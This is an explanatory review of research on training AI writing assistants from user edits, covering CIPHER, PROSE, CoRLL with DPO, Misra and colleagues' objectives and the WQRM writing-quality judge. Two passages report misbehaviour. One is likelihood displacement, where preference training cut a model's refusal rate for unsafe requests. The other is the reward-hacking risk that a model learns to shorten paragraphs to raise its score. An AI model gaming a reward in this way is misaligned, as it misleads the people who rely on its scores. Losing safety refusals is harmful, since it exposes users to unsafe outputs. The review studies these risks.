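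Three people also edited a mix of 20 summaries to fit preferences they were given. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, with a total edit distance of 211, compared with 77% and 98 for summaries written with the true preference. This suggests that people can see the improvement, but it doesn't show that CIPHER could have learned the preferences from people's edits. The three editors also weren't applying their own preferences.

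*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* tested that missing step with two simpler methods. One keeps a running list of inferred preferences, and the other puts the last five edit pairs in the prompt. When GPT-4o simulated the user, both methods beat a baseline that doesn't learn from edits after a single edit, then stopped improving. When 30 people each revised ten summaries for either children or busy managers, putting the edit pairs in the prompt brought no significant improvement.

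The list of preferences did bring one, but the study treats it as unreliable. Only eight people were left in that group, and all of them seem to have cut sentences rather than rephrased them. The experiment as a whole was also weak. It excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, mostly for working implausibly fast or leaving the first summary untouched. It also left out the retrieval of similar contexts, so it isn't a direct test of CIPHER.

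Still, its comparison of the edits themselves helps explain why simulated users are easier to learn from. GPT-4o's style was more extreme and more consistent than people's, and it never got tired. For the children's audience, its revised summaries averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. The model correctly inferred from one person's edits that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but the note didn't include the summary's original or desired length, and later summaries were no shorter. Misra and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on Gao's two tasks, made their simulation a little more lifelike by adding a "weak" user who acts on only some of the preferences in each edit.

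Unedited drafts are a particular problem for CIPHER. If a tired user accepts a summary in the wrong style, CIPHER stores the wrong preference again and becomes more likely to retrieve it.

Even people who try to make an AI draft sound like themselves don't edit it all the way to their own style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, until they sounded like their own writing, and wrote other texts unaided for comparison. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's style, but by an automatic measure the results were still closer to the model's writing than to their own. The participants felt that the edited texts represented them as well as their unaided ones did. An assistant that learns from such edits will learn what a person accepts, which is not quite how they write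 but may be enough to reduce editing.

### Newer assistants tested with real users

*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that an assistant can learn readable preferences from people. Thirty people each completed 20 tasks with an AI agent, either writing abstracts for computer science papers or making charts. They could edit the result directly, send messages, change the agent's plan or correct the criteria for a good result. After each task, a language model used this feedback to write instructions for doing the work and notes on the user's preferences. The user could edit both.

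For each abstract, the researchers measured what share of the user's final criteria the agent's first attempt met, before the user had commented on it. Agents with notes from earlier tasks met 85.4%, and the same agents without notes met 81.7%. The finished abstracts, after the user's help, met 89.5%, so the notes achieved nearly half of the possible gain. For charts, the score rose from 77.0% to 86.9%. Each group had only five people, and a language model did most of the grading, but the preferences came from real people.

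The researchers took records from people whose agent had not been learning and built one set of notes from messages alone and another from everything the users did, including their edits. On abstracts, the notes from messages raised the score from 80.8% to 81.9%, while the fuller notes raised it to 84.9%. Edits were only one of the extra signals, but the difference suggests that people show an assistant things they don't put into a message. The agents picked up more than 70% of what users wanted in terminology and surface form, but only a little over 40% of what they wanted in how to frame the research problem.

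*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to organising a seminar series. It turns the organiser's edits into email templates and written policies, such as when to send a reminder. Ten people used it on two consecutive days with simulated speakers, and their average rating of the effort involved fell from 3.20 to 1.88 out of 7. The drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054), and because there was no comparison group, some of it could come from participants getting used to the software. One participant reported that edits to greetings and phrasing carried over, "so I edited fewer times this time".

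### What a readable preference can hold

Storing a preference as a phrase, such as "concise bullet points", avoids the cost and safety risks of fine-tuning a model for each user, and the user can correct the phrase. But CIPHER merges old phrases and copies them to new contexts, so deleting the entry for one edit may leave its influence in dozens of others. Gao and colleagues want assistants to ask permission before learning from edits and to let users withdraw that permission at any time, which would require tracing those copies or clearing the whole store.

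Letting users correct the description also assumes that they know what they want. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) asked 50 people when they would like help with drafting. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had almost no bearing on their choices. Predictions based on their stated preferences were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for predictions based on their choices. The gap is small and the study was about when to help, not about style, but a user's correction may not always improve the description.

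Putting a style into words also loses some of it. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built a successor to CIPHER called PROSE, which learns from texts the user wrote unaided. PROSE writes its own version using its current description of the user's preferences, compares this with the user's text, revises the description and tries again, up to five times. It then drops any part of the description that the user's other texts don't support. On a scale from 0 (the model is given no preference) to 100 (it is given the true one), PROSE scored about 73 and CIPHER, adapted to learn from the same texts, about 40. But showing the model the user's texts as examples scored about 84, and combining them with PROSE's description scored about 88. The descriptions were better at capturing tone and the examples at capturing format. With GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models tested, PROSE scored slightly higher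 than the examples, so descriptions may improve as models do.

Long notes also add to the input each time they are used. When Wang, Gandhi and colleagues trained some of their agents' weights instead of keeping notes, the agents improved on abstracts by the same 3.7 points with 63% fewer input tokens.

The more basic limit is that CIPHER learns only about style. It prompts the model to infer the user's "generic preference in terms of writing style and formatting" from the draft and the edited text, without the source article. If someone corrects the date of a meeting in an email, the reason for the edit isn't a style preference, and the model has no way to check what it is. The experiment could not reveal this problem because the simulated user also lacked the source and revised drafts only for style.

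An assistant for professionals would have to recognise which corrections should apply to later requests. In *Learning What to Keep*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to split a user's comments into single rules and store only those that apply beyond the current request. This beat the best alternative by 1.1 to 1.6 points out of 100. Asking the same models, without the training, to update a description made almost no difference. The comments were simulated and stated the user's wishes in words, whereas a model has to infer those wishes from an edit. Jeong and colleagues take on the harder task of sorting clinicians' edits in this way.

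## Fine-tuning a language model on logged edits

CIPHER doesn't change the model's weights, which suits a single user with a few dozen edits. A company with thousands of users may have enough edits to train the model, but it has to decide what each edit is evidence of. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that edits usually make drafts better. Misra and colleagues make stronger assumptions about how people edit, and use them to compare the three readings of an edit pair described at the start. Both groups proved theorems and tested their methods on simulated users, so nobody yet knows how well the results carry over to professionals.

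### What it means for an edit to be an improvement

In coactive learning, the system proposes an output and the user responds with a better one, though not necessarily the best. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, introduced this approach for systems such as search engines and mentioned correcting machine translations as another use. Tucker and colleagues extended the approach to language models.

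The theory supposes that each text has a value to the user, which the system never observes. It sees only that the user replaced one text with another. To prove that a system can learn from this, Shivaswamy and Joachims needed to describe how much better the replacement is. They call feedback α-informative if the edit closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the draft and the best possible text:

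value(final text) − value(draft) ≥ α × [value(best text) − value(draft)]

Suppose the draft is worth 4, the best text is worth 10 and α is 0.5. The gap is 6, so the edit must gain at least 3, bringing the final text to at least 7. With α at 0.1, the final text would only need to be worth 4.6. With α at 1, every edit would have to produce the best possible text. A developer who treats final texts as correct answers is assuming this.

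Some edits will fall short, so the theory adds a slack term, ξ, for the shortfall. If the final text in this example is worth only 6, ξ is 1. If the user makes the draft worse and it ends up at 3, ξ is 4. The learning algorithm doesn't need the values of α or ξ, which appear only in the guarantee.

The guarantee is about regret, the average gap in value between the best text and the draft the system produced. If the best text is always worth 10 and three drafts are worth 4, 7 and 9, the regret is (6 + 3 + 1) / 3, or about 3.3. Over T rounds, Tucker and colleagues prove that

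regret ≤ (total ranking loss + total slack) / (αT)

The ranking loss measures how much value the model loses by scoring a worse text above a better one. The system always offers the text that its model scores highest, so whenever the user improves on a draft, the model had ranked the two texts in the wrong order. The value the user adds therefore equals the ranking loss. By the definition of α, the gap to the best text is at most the sum of the value the user added and the slack, divided by α.

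A system that gets better at ranking edited texts above drafts also gets closer to the best text, even if no user ever writes that text. Weak edits slow this progress, since the bound is five times as large when α is 0.1 as when it is 0.5. Bad edits can stop it. For example, if the slack averages 0.5 per round and α is 0.5, the bound never falls below 1, however many edits the system collects.

For simple models that score a text by adding up weighted features, Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that the ranking part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of edits, so halving it takes four times as many edits. No algorithm can do better in general. Tucker and colleagues have no such formula for language models, so their theorem tells developers that they need accurate ranking but not how many edits they need to reach it.

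Shivaswamy and Joachims checked with real people whether ordinary behaviour provides improvements, but they used clicks instead of edits. Using data from a study in which 16 undergraduates answered questions with Google, they moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list. Five assessors judged the new list better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. This is encouraging, but a professional's edits could easily be more or less reliable than a student's clicks.

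### How DPO learns from a pair of texts

To train on edit pairs, a developer needs to relate the user's choice between two texts to how much the user values each one. Developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model (1952), in which the probability that a person prefers text A to text B is σ(value of A − value of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If the texts are equally good, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the draft is worth 4 and the final text 7, the probability that the person prefers the final text is about 95%.

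Developers used to fit a separate reward model to such choices and then train the language model to produce text with high rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a shortcut, known as DPO. It starts from the usual goal of raising the reward without moving too far from the original model. The ideal model for this goal multiplies the original probability of each text by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original.

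This relationship also works in reverse. If p is the probability a model gives to a text and p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, the reward equals β log(p/p₀) plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. That quantity cancels when comparing two texts for the same prompt. The developer can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and never train a reward model. For an input x, a draft y and a final text y′, the loss is

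loss = −log σ( β log[p(y′ | x) / p₀(y′ | x)] − β log[p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] )

In the note about the sore knee, suppose the original model gave the draft, "Patient reports mild pain", a probability of 0.20 and the doctor's version, "Patient denies pain", a probability of 0.02. Before training, p and p₀ are equal, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the doctor's version to 0.04 and halves that of the draft to 0.10, then with β at 0.5, the number inside σ is 0.5 × (0.693 + 0.693) = 0.693. Since σ(0.693) is 0.667, the loss falls to −log 0.667, or 0.405.

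The model is still more likely to write the draft than the correction, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two texts' changes in log probability from the original model. If the probability of the doctor's version fell to half its original value, 0.01, and that of the draft fell to an eighth, 0.025, the loss would again be 0.405, even though training had made the model less likely to write the correction.

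### CoRLL and its three experiments

Tucker and colleagues call their algorithm CoRLL. It applies DPO while the system is in use:

1. The model writes one or more responses to a prompt.
2. The system shows the user the response with the highest p/p₀, its estimate of the most valuable one.
3. The user improves the response.
4. The system stores the two texts as a preference pair.
5. After collecting a batch, typically of 64 pairs, the system makes one DPO update to the weights.

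The theorem assumes that the user sees the text the model scores highest out of all possible texts. Nobody can search all of them, so step 2 approximates this by choosing the highest-scoring text from a small sample. In the smallest experiment, choosing from three responses worked better than generating one, and choosing from nine helped little more. The larger experiments generated one response to reduce computation.

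The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (with a model of 7 billion weights), replying as a helpful assistant (13 billion) and continuing film reviews in a positive tone (124 million). All three models are small by current standards. For each task, Tucker and colleagues first trained an expert model to simulate the user, whose edits they kept deliberately modest. In one version, the expert wrote five candidate texts and returned the worst one that was still better than the draft. In another, it rewrote only the last 5 to 20 tokens of the draft.

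For comparison, the same models were trained on ordinary preference data. The model wrote two responses, the expert's reward identified the better one without error, and the model was then trained on the pair with DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's text to the original model's.

| Task | Smallest available improvement | The same, with some edits that made the text worse | Ordinary comparison, no errors |
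|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 67.4% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
| Assistant replies | 58.8% | 58.9% | 54.4% |

Learning from edits was clearly more effective here, and rewriting just the last five tokens of each summary somewhat improved the expert's reward. The comparison is uneven, though, because each edit contained text from a better writer, while the ordinary comparisons contained only the learner's own attempts. Tucker and colleagues see this as the main advantage of edits, since the user shows the model possibilities that it would take a long time to find by chance. Edits made by people should have the same advantage.

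The middle column is probably weaker evidence than it looks for CoRLL's ability to cope with bad edits. A bad edit occurred when none of the expert's candidates was better than the draft and the simulated user returned the best of them anyway. Bad edits became more common as the drafts improved, eventually making up more than 35% of the pairs for summaries and more than 45% for replies. But most were probably only slightly worse than the draft, because the best of several attempts by an expert is unlikely to be much worse.

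In a more controlled test on film reviews, Tucker and colleagues deliberately made the simulated user return a worse text in some pairs. The model kept learning even when about 40% of the pairs favored the worse text. The user again chose the best of the worse candidates from a set of 100. The result suggests that a system can tolerate many pointless edits. It provides little evidence about what happens when a tired doctor deletes an important finding, which the theory would count as one edit with a very large slack.

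They also varied the strength of the edits on this task by setting α between 0.1 and 1. Stronger edits led to faster learning, and even the weakest were about as useful as ordinary comparisons. These values overstate the real α, because they used the best of the expert's 100 candidates in place of the best possible text.

In all three experiments, the user was an expert model trained with DPO, so its preferences had exactly the mathematical form that DPO assumes, and they never changed. This setup was unusually favorable to DPO, since people's preferences may not have that form.

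### Three ways to train on the same log

CoRLL treats every edit as one half of a comparison. Misra and colleagues ask when this is better than the alternatives, given a log that the developer has already collected. They turn the three readings of an edit pair into three objectives:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** maximises the average of log p(y′ | x), the log-probability of the final texts. The drafts play no part.
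- **DPO** minimises the average of the loss given above, with the logged draft as y and the final text as y′.
- **Learning from cost** first fits a predictor f to the amount of editing c, by minimising the average of (f(x, y) − c)². The model then writes new drafts, and training minimises f̄(x, y) + β log[p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)], which is the predicted cost plus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

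The bar over f marks the cautious version of this method, in which f̄ assigns each new draft the highest cost predicted by any predictor consistent with the log. This discourages the model from drifting towards strange drafts whose cost a single predictor underestimates. Finding that highest cost is impractical for large models, so Misra and colleagues have a theorem about learning from cost but no experimental result.

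### The balance assumption

Misra and colleagues compare the methods against an ideal model, defined as the one that best keeps the expected editing low without moving too far from the original model. As in DPO, this ideal model has a known form. The probability it gives a text y is proportional to p₀(y | x) × e^(−c(x, y)/β), where c(x, y) is the average amount of editing the text would need.

They then assume that users edit towards this ideal in a particular way. For any two texts A and B,

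(chance of changing A into B) / (chance of changing B into A) = (ideal probability of B) / (ideal probability of A)

If the ideal model writes B with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.2, users must change A into B three times as often as they change B into A. For example, they might change A into B 30% of the time and B into A 10% of the time. Misra and colleagues also assume that the user has at least a probability γ of turning any draft into the single best text. γ is high for a thorough editor and low for someone who fixes one problem at a time.

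These assumptions imply that editing leaves at most a fraction 1 − γ of the original distance between the model's output and the ideal. They also imply that edit pairs follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which a text that needs less editing has a higher value. This justifies using DPO on edit pairs, even though DPO was designed for pairs in which both texts come from a model.

It is harder to say which real users meet the balance assumption. In the only worked example that Misra and colleagues give, the user replaces the draft instead of editing it. Whatever the draft was, this user produces a favourite text with some fixed probability and each other text with the same smaller probability.

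The assumption fails for corrections that go only one way. A careful doctor changes a wrong dose into the right one and never does the reverse, so the ideal model would have to give the wrong dose a probability of zero. But it gives a nonzero probability to everything the original model could write.

Allowing for an occasional slip doesn't really solve this, because the assumption is still that the longer an edit is, the more often the doctor makes it than the reverse. In a 168-word note, a wrong dose might add 0.006 to the expected edit distance, while paragraphs where the doctor wants bullet points might add 0.5. If the original model is equally likely to write either version in each case and β is about 0.11, the formula implies that the doctor changes paragraphs into bullet points 100 times as often as the reverse, but corrects a wrong dose only about 6% more often than introducing one.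 A much smaller β would make the preference for the correct dose strong enough, but the formatting preference absurdly strong. The assumption is more plausible for style, where people sometimes change their minds in both directions and a bigger change usually reflects a stronger preference.

The definition of the ideal model also shares a weakness with edit cost, because both favour texts that hurried users accept without reading. If users' edits rely on information the model lacked, the ideal model can't reliably reproduce them. A later section covers this problem for clinical notes.

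### When each method should do best

With supervised fine-tuning, more data reduces the error only down to a floor, because the model learns to write what users typically leave after editing, which is still some way from the ideal. The floor depends on 1 − γ and on how far the original model was from the ideal. However large the log, up to a fifth of that original distance may remain when γ is 0.8, and up to nine-tenths when γ is 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning should therefore work best when users edit thoroughly or when the original model already needs little correction.

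DPO has no such floor, because it uses only the direction of each edit. But it needs a log with good coverage: the pairs must reveal the differences between the trained model and the ideal one. If users never edited the greetings in their emails, for example, the pairs would show little about which greeting they prefer. The number of examples the theorem requires also rises steeply if training can move the model's probabilities far from those of the original model.

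Learning from cost has no floor either, and its theorem doesn't need the balance assumption. But the original model must write near-ideal drafts reasonably often, because the log contains costs only for drafts it wrote. The relationship between a draft and its cost must also be simple enough to learn. Misra and colleagues expect the method to be most useful when these conditions hold but the log has poor coverage for DPO.

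All three methods need about four times as many examples to halve the error that more data can remove. The theorems give a sufficient number of examples, which may be more than necessary, so they can suggest which method suits a log but cannot prove that one will beat another.

Misra and colleagues prove that a developer can get below the floor for supervised fine-tuning and approach the ideal by training on final texts, releasing the new model, collecting edits to its drafts and training again. With γ at 0.5, each round at least halves the remaining distance, apart from errors due to limited data, so three rounds leave at most about an eighth of the original distance. At that γ, each round in their proof needs roughly four times as many edits as the one before. They didn't test this procedure, but a later section describes a code editor whose developer retrains its model within hours.

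### Testing the methods on simulated edits

Misra and colleagues experimented with the summary and email tasks that Gao and colleagues created for CIPHER, with four sources of documents for each. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, wrote the drafts. Qwen3 32B, a larger one from Alibaba, edited them to fit hidden preferences that depended on the document's source. This produced 20,000 examples for summaries and 10,000 for emails.

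Misra and colleagues collected each log twice, once from a strong user and once from a weak user. The strong user edited the draft to fit every preference for that source, such as "second person narrative", "brief" and "show emotions". The weak user edited to fit only some of them each time. The same text would satisfy both users, but the weak user's edits approach it more slowly, which corresponds to a lower γ. Each trained model then wrote 200 new drafts, and a strong user edited them regardless of which user had produced the training log. Each test was repeated three times.

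They also tried two ways of combining the methods. An early ensemble is one model trained on the DPO and supervised objectives together, with the supervised objective weighted by a number λ. A late ensemble chooses one of three trained models (the supervised one, the DPO one or the early ensemble) to write each new draft.

The table shows the average edit distance in words, divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better. The last column shows each method's largest gap from the best method in any of the four settings.

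| Method | Summaries, strong user's log | Summaries, weak user's log | Emails, strong user's log | Emails, weak user's log | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 | 0.736 ± 0.10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 | 0.577 ± 0.19 |
| DPO | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.870 ± 0.11 |
| Early ensemble | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 | 0.161 ± 0.01 |
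| Late ensemble | 0.277 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.374 | 0.159 ± 0.04 |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the results the theory predicts. On summaries, training on the strong user's edits cut editing by more than 40%, while training on the weak user's edits hardly reduced it. On emails, the difference was in the same direction but much smaller.

DPO learned less from the thorough editor than from the lazy one, even though the theorem about DPO doesn't depend on how thorough the edits are. On emails it was the best method, though with the strong user's log it beat the early ensemble only by a small margin. On summaries with the strong user's log, it was worse than not training. It was again worse when Misra and colleagues replaced the test user with another model, Llama 3.3 70B. Drafts from DPO then scored 0.965 and drafts from the untrained model 0.850, where lower is better.

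On summaries with the strong user's log, the early ensemble, which combines the two objectives, needed less than half as much editing as supervised fine-tuning alone. It still sometimes confused the sources, and once wrote questions and answers about a scientific paper when the user wanted foreshadowing and emojis. On emails with the weak user's log, it was barely better than no training. Misra and colleagues suspect that they chose a poor value of λ.

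### Choosing among trained models during use

The late ensemble is meant for a developer who can't tell in advance which method will work. It uses a bandit algorithm, a standard way of choosing repeatedly between options whose quality is uncertain. After trying every model once, the system gives each a score before every draft and uses the model with the lowest:

score = average editing so far − a × √(log t / N)

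Here t is the current round number, N is how many times the system has used that model, and a controls how much the system explores. The subtracted term favours models the system has rarely tried. Misra and colleagues set a to 150, based on the untrained model's approximate average editing cost.

Suppose one model has written 90 drafts that needed 50 edits on average, and another has written 10 that needed 80. In the next round, the first model's score is about 50 − 34 = 16 and the second's is about 80 − 102 = −22. The system tries the second model again, even though its drafts have needed more edits, because ten drafts are weak evidence. As evidence builds up, the system uses the better model more often.

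The late ensemble had the smallest worst-case gap, 0.159 compared with 0.161 for the early ensemble, but this difference is much smaller than the reported error of 0.04. The late ensemble was never the best method in any single setting, partly because exploration gives users some drafts from worse models, which need extra editing.

The case for the late ensemble is slightly stronger if the gaps are calculated from the averages in the table, which gives 0.084 for the late ensemble and 0.150 for the early one. The published figures probably average the worst gap from each run instead. But the averages are unreliable too. With the strong user's log for emails, the late ensemble scored 0.420, worse than any of the three models it switches between. Switching between models should not, on average, need more editing than always using the worst of them, so this is probably chance. With the other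 test user, the gaps were 0.086 and 0.096, again within the reported error.

The idea still seems sensible for a real product because it measures how much current users edit, which is what the developer cares about. However, the developer has to train and run several models, and some users get drafts from the weaker ones. Misra and colleagues also leave the untrained model out of the set they describe. Including it would be an easy safeguard, since training sometimes made the drafts worse.

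### Why DPO may struggle with edits

Misra and colleagues report that models trained with DPO, alone or in the early ensemble, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the 1,000-token limit. The researchers cut off any output that began repeating a stretch of 200 characters, and applied this rule to every method. Without it, the results for DPO might have been even worse.

The choice of settings such as the learning rate may also have put DPO at a disadvantage. The settings were chosen to give the highest probability to 200 held-out final texts, which is the supervised objective. DPO doesn't directly aim for this, so other settings might have reduced editing more.

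A more fundamental problem may be that the loss falls while the correction becomes less likely, as in the knee example. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). When they trained models to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell and the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over other responses, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports that the average log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected texts fell after DPO.

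Razin and colleagues show that displacement is more likely the more similar the two texts are, which is a concern for edit pairs because most edits leave most of the draft in place. In their theory, adding a supervised term reduces the problem, which would help explain why the early ensemble did so well on summaries. But DPO did better with the weak user's edits than with the strong user's, which counts against this explanation because the weak user's edits should have been closer to the drafts and so caused more displacement. This may be because the relevant similarity is between the model's internal representations of the texts, which shared wording doesn't reliably predict. The simplest check would have been to see how the probabilities of the final texts changed, but Misra and colleagues didn't report this.

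Other work suggests that pairs of similar texts can be valuable if the difference between them matters. *DCRM* (2025) proposes rating a preference pair by how much better the preferred text is relative to how much the two texts differ. By this measure, a one-word edit that corrects a diagnosis is a much better training example than a complete rewrite that improves the text only slightly.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the parts of a response that they liked or disliked and explained why. A model then rewrote the disliked parts one at a time, and each new version formed a preference pair with the previous one. Training on these small edits worked better than training on ordinary comparisons or on complete rewrites. However, an edit log contains only the change, without the marks and explanations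 that these annotators provided.

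## Professional writers' edits as training data for judging prose

Ordinary edit logs rarely include the reason for a change, but a researcher can pay editors to supply one. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired 18 writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs produced by language models. All had trained on Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, the usual American degree for creative writers. They made 8,035 edits and labelled each with the kind of fault it corrected. The collection is called LAMP, for "Language model Authored, Manually Polished".

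### Labelling the faults

To get drafts like those people request in practice, the researchers took published paragraphs, mostly fiction from the New Yorker, and had GPT-4o turn each into a question. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, all since superseded, then each answered about a third of the questions. The researchers had already instructed the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

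Eight writers first edited 200 of these answers and described each problem in their own words. The researchers merged about 50 descriptions into seven categories, keeping only those that at least four writers had raised. The categories were awkward word choice and phrasing (28% of the edits in the full corpus), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary or redundant exposition (18%), cliché (17%), purple prose, lack of specificity and detail, and inconsistent tense. The 18 writers then used this list and chose "other" for only 10 edits.

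For example, one draft contained the sentence "Janet lay in bed each night, her mind a whirlpool of restless thoughts". A writer marked it as a cliché and rewrote it as "Each night, Janet lay prone in her bed and unable to sleep".

The writers also scored every paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing it. Their standards varied widely (one writer's median score for the unedited drafts was 7 and another's was 2), so the researchers adjusted the scores for each writer's average and spread. On the adjusted scale, the three models did not differ significantly. The models' fiction averaged 4.5 and their non-fiction between 5.0 and 5.2. The writers also corrected each kind of fault in similar proportions across the three models.

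Writers edited worse drafts more, but the correlation between a draft's score and its edit distance was only −0.31. Edit distance is therefore a weak guide to the writer's opinion of the draft, which is a problem for using it as a reward.

### From edits to a score

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used a version of the corpus with 1,282 pairs to train what they call Writing Quality Reward Models, or WQRM. In one pair, the narrator is waiting in a car during a storm. The draft has an adjusted score of 3.3 and the edited version 7.0. This gives four training examples:

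- the draft alone, with 3.3 as the correct score
- the edited version alone, with 7.0 as the correct score
- the draft followed by the edited version, with "2" as the better text
- the edited version followed by the draft, with "1" as the better text

The most accurate WQRM is based on ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model that converts a paragraph into a vector rather than generating text. A final layer turns the vector into a score from 1 to 10. Training reduces the squared error of these scores and, for the comparisons, makes the correct answer more likely. Unlike DPO, this trains a separate judge and leaves the model that writes the drafts unchanged.

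The judge is trained on the two texts and the writer's scores, without the category labels. Since the person who edited a paragraph also scored the edited version, the judge has partly learned to predict how satisfied writers are with their own work.

### Comparison with general-purpose models as judges

Developers often ask a general-purpose language model which of two texts is better. To compare such models with WQRM, Chakrabarty and colleagues combined five datasets into a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons. The table shows how often each judge picked the text that the dataset treats as better, so guessing would score about 50%. The AI detector is Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text.

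| Texts compared | WQRM | o3 | o1 | GPT-4o | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Yorker authors and AI imitations | 99.8% | 67.7% | 25.8% | 7.5% | 100.0% |
| Short stories by people and AI | 80.6% | 85.4% | 67.4% | 56.2% | 72.6% |
| LAMP paragraphs, edited and unedited | 72.6% | 41.4% | 39.8% | 37.8% | 56.5% |
| Acclaimed authors and MFA students imitating them | 67.3% | 67.5% | 68.7% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
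| AI texts judged by the public | 51.0% | 59.6% | 56.7% | 55.4% | 48.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 64.3% | 51.7% | 40.9% | 65.0% |

In the first row, GPT-4o chose the AI imitation over the published author more than nine times out of ten. Showing it five examples raised its overall average to 54.3%, and further examples didn't help.

WQRM's lead over o3 is less secure than it looks from the averages. An AI detector gets a perfect score in the first row without judging quality, and the LAMP paragraphs come from the same corpus as WQRM's training data. On the other three datasets, o3 averages 70.8% and WQRM 66.3%. Training on edits removed the preference for AI prose that GPT-4o and o1 showed, but it's not clear that it produced a better judge of writing than the strongest general model of early 2025.

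Later benchmarks also found general models weak at judging prose. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested judges on pairs of texts that did not differ in grammar, factual accuracy or length. General models averaged 53.9% accuracy and models trained to score text averaged 58.2%, although the best of these reached 81.8% in English. Models that reasoned before answering were no better.

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested WQRM on new material. They asked 26 professional writers to judge individual expressions in 100 passages by people and AI. Passages with higher WQRM scores contained more expressions that the writers judged creative and more that they judged suited to their context. These associations were modest, with odds ratios of about 1.3. The AI detector's scores predicted neither judgment, so WQRM seems to measure more than whether a machine wrote the text.

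Saakyan and colleagues point out that a single score for a whole passage is hard to interpret. Newer general models can comment on particular phrases, but they're not yet good at finding the bad ones. On a scale where 100 means a perfect match with the writers, GPT-5 scored 41 at finding original expressions and 14 at finding expressions that didn't fit.

### Using the score to choose a revision

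The labels are more useful for teaching a model to revise. In the 2024 study, the researchers showed models examples of the writers' edits, then had the models find and rewrite the faults in new paragraphs. Twelve of the original writers ranked three versions of each paragraph from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), without seeing any paragraph they had edited. Writer-edited versions had an average rank of 1.5, model-edited versions 2.0 and unedited drafts 2.5.

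Telling the model which passages a writer had marked made no difference, so rewriting seems to be harder than finding what to rewrite. Models were good at simplifying purple prose but bad at adding specific detail. For a sentence about Janet, the model wrote "Janet lay in bed each night, unable to sleep", which is arguably better than the writer's version.

The 2025 study added WQRM to this process. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama to mark faults, rewrite them and insert the new wording. These models revised each of 100 drafts 20 times, and WQRM scored the revisions. The researchers discarded any revision that scored below the original draft, then showed nine professional writers the draft, a random revision and the highest-scoring one.

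The drafts had an average rank of 2.26, the random revisions 2.09 and the top-scoring ones 1.58. Most of the improvement came from choosing among the revisions, since a typical revision was only slightly better than the draft.

The writers preferred the text that WQRM scored higher 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. The score can therefore help reject a clearly worse version, but it's little better than chance when two versions have close scores.

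Choosing from 20 revisions also gives limited opportunity to exploit flaws in the score. Training a model to maximise the score would carry a greater risk of reward hacking. Writers deleted text more than twice as often as they inserted it, so the model might learn to raise its score by shortening every paragraph.

In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) observed that models scatter their edits and often change the meaning, while people tend to make self-contained changes that preserve it. They combined rewards for keeping the meaning, reading fluently, following a human-like pattern and making the argument more appropriate. The user can accept or reject each suggestion separately, which would produce a more informative edit log.

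### What commissioned edits add and lose

Unlike a log of ordinary work, LAMP gives a reason for every edit, though only as a category. Fuller explanations seem to help. When the researchers trained Llama to compare paragraphs, adding written explanations to the training data raised its accuracy on the benchmark from 57.6% to 70.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than the writers, generated these explanations by imitating five examples from two professionals, and a company could generate explanations for an ordinary log the same way.

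The quality scores would be harder to reconstruct, because one can infer from a log only that the final text is better than the draft. ModernBERT reached an accuracy of 67.7% when trained on such comparisons alone, 73.4% on the scores alone, and 74.3% on both. But Llama did worse with scores than with comparisons, so the benefit of the scores may depend on the model.

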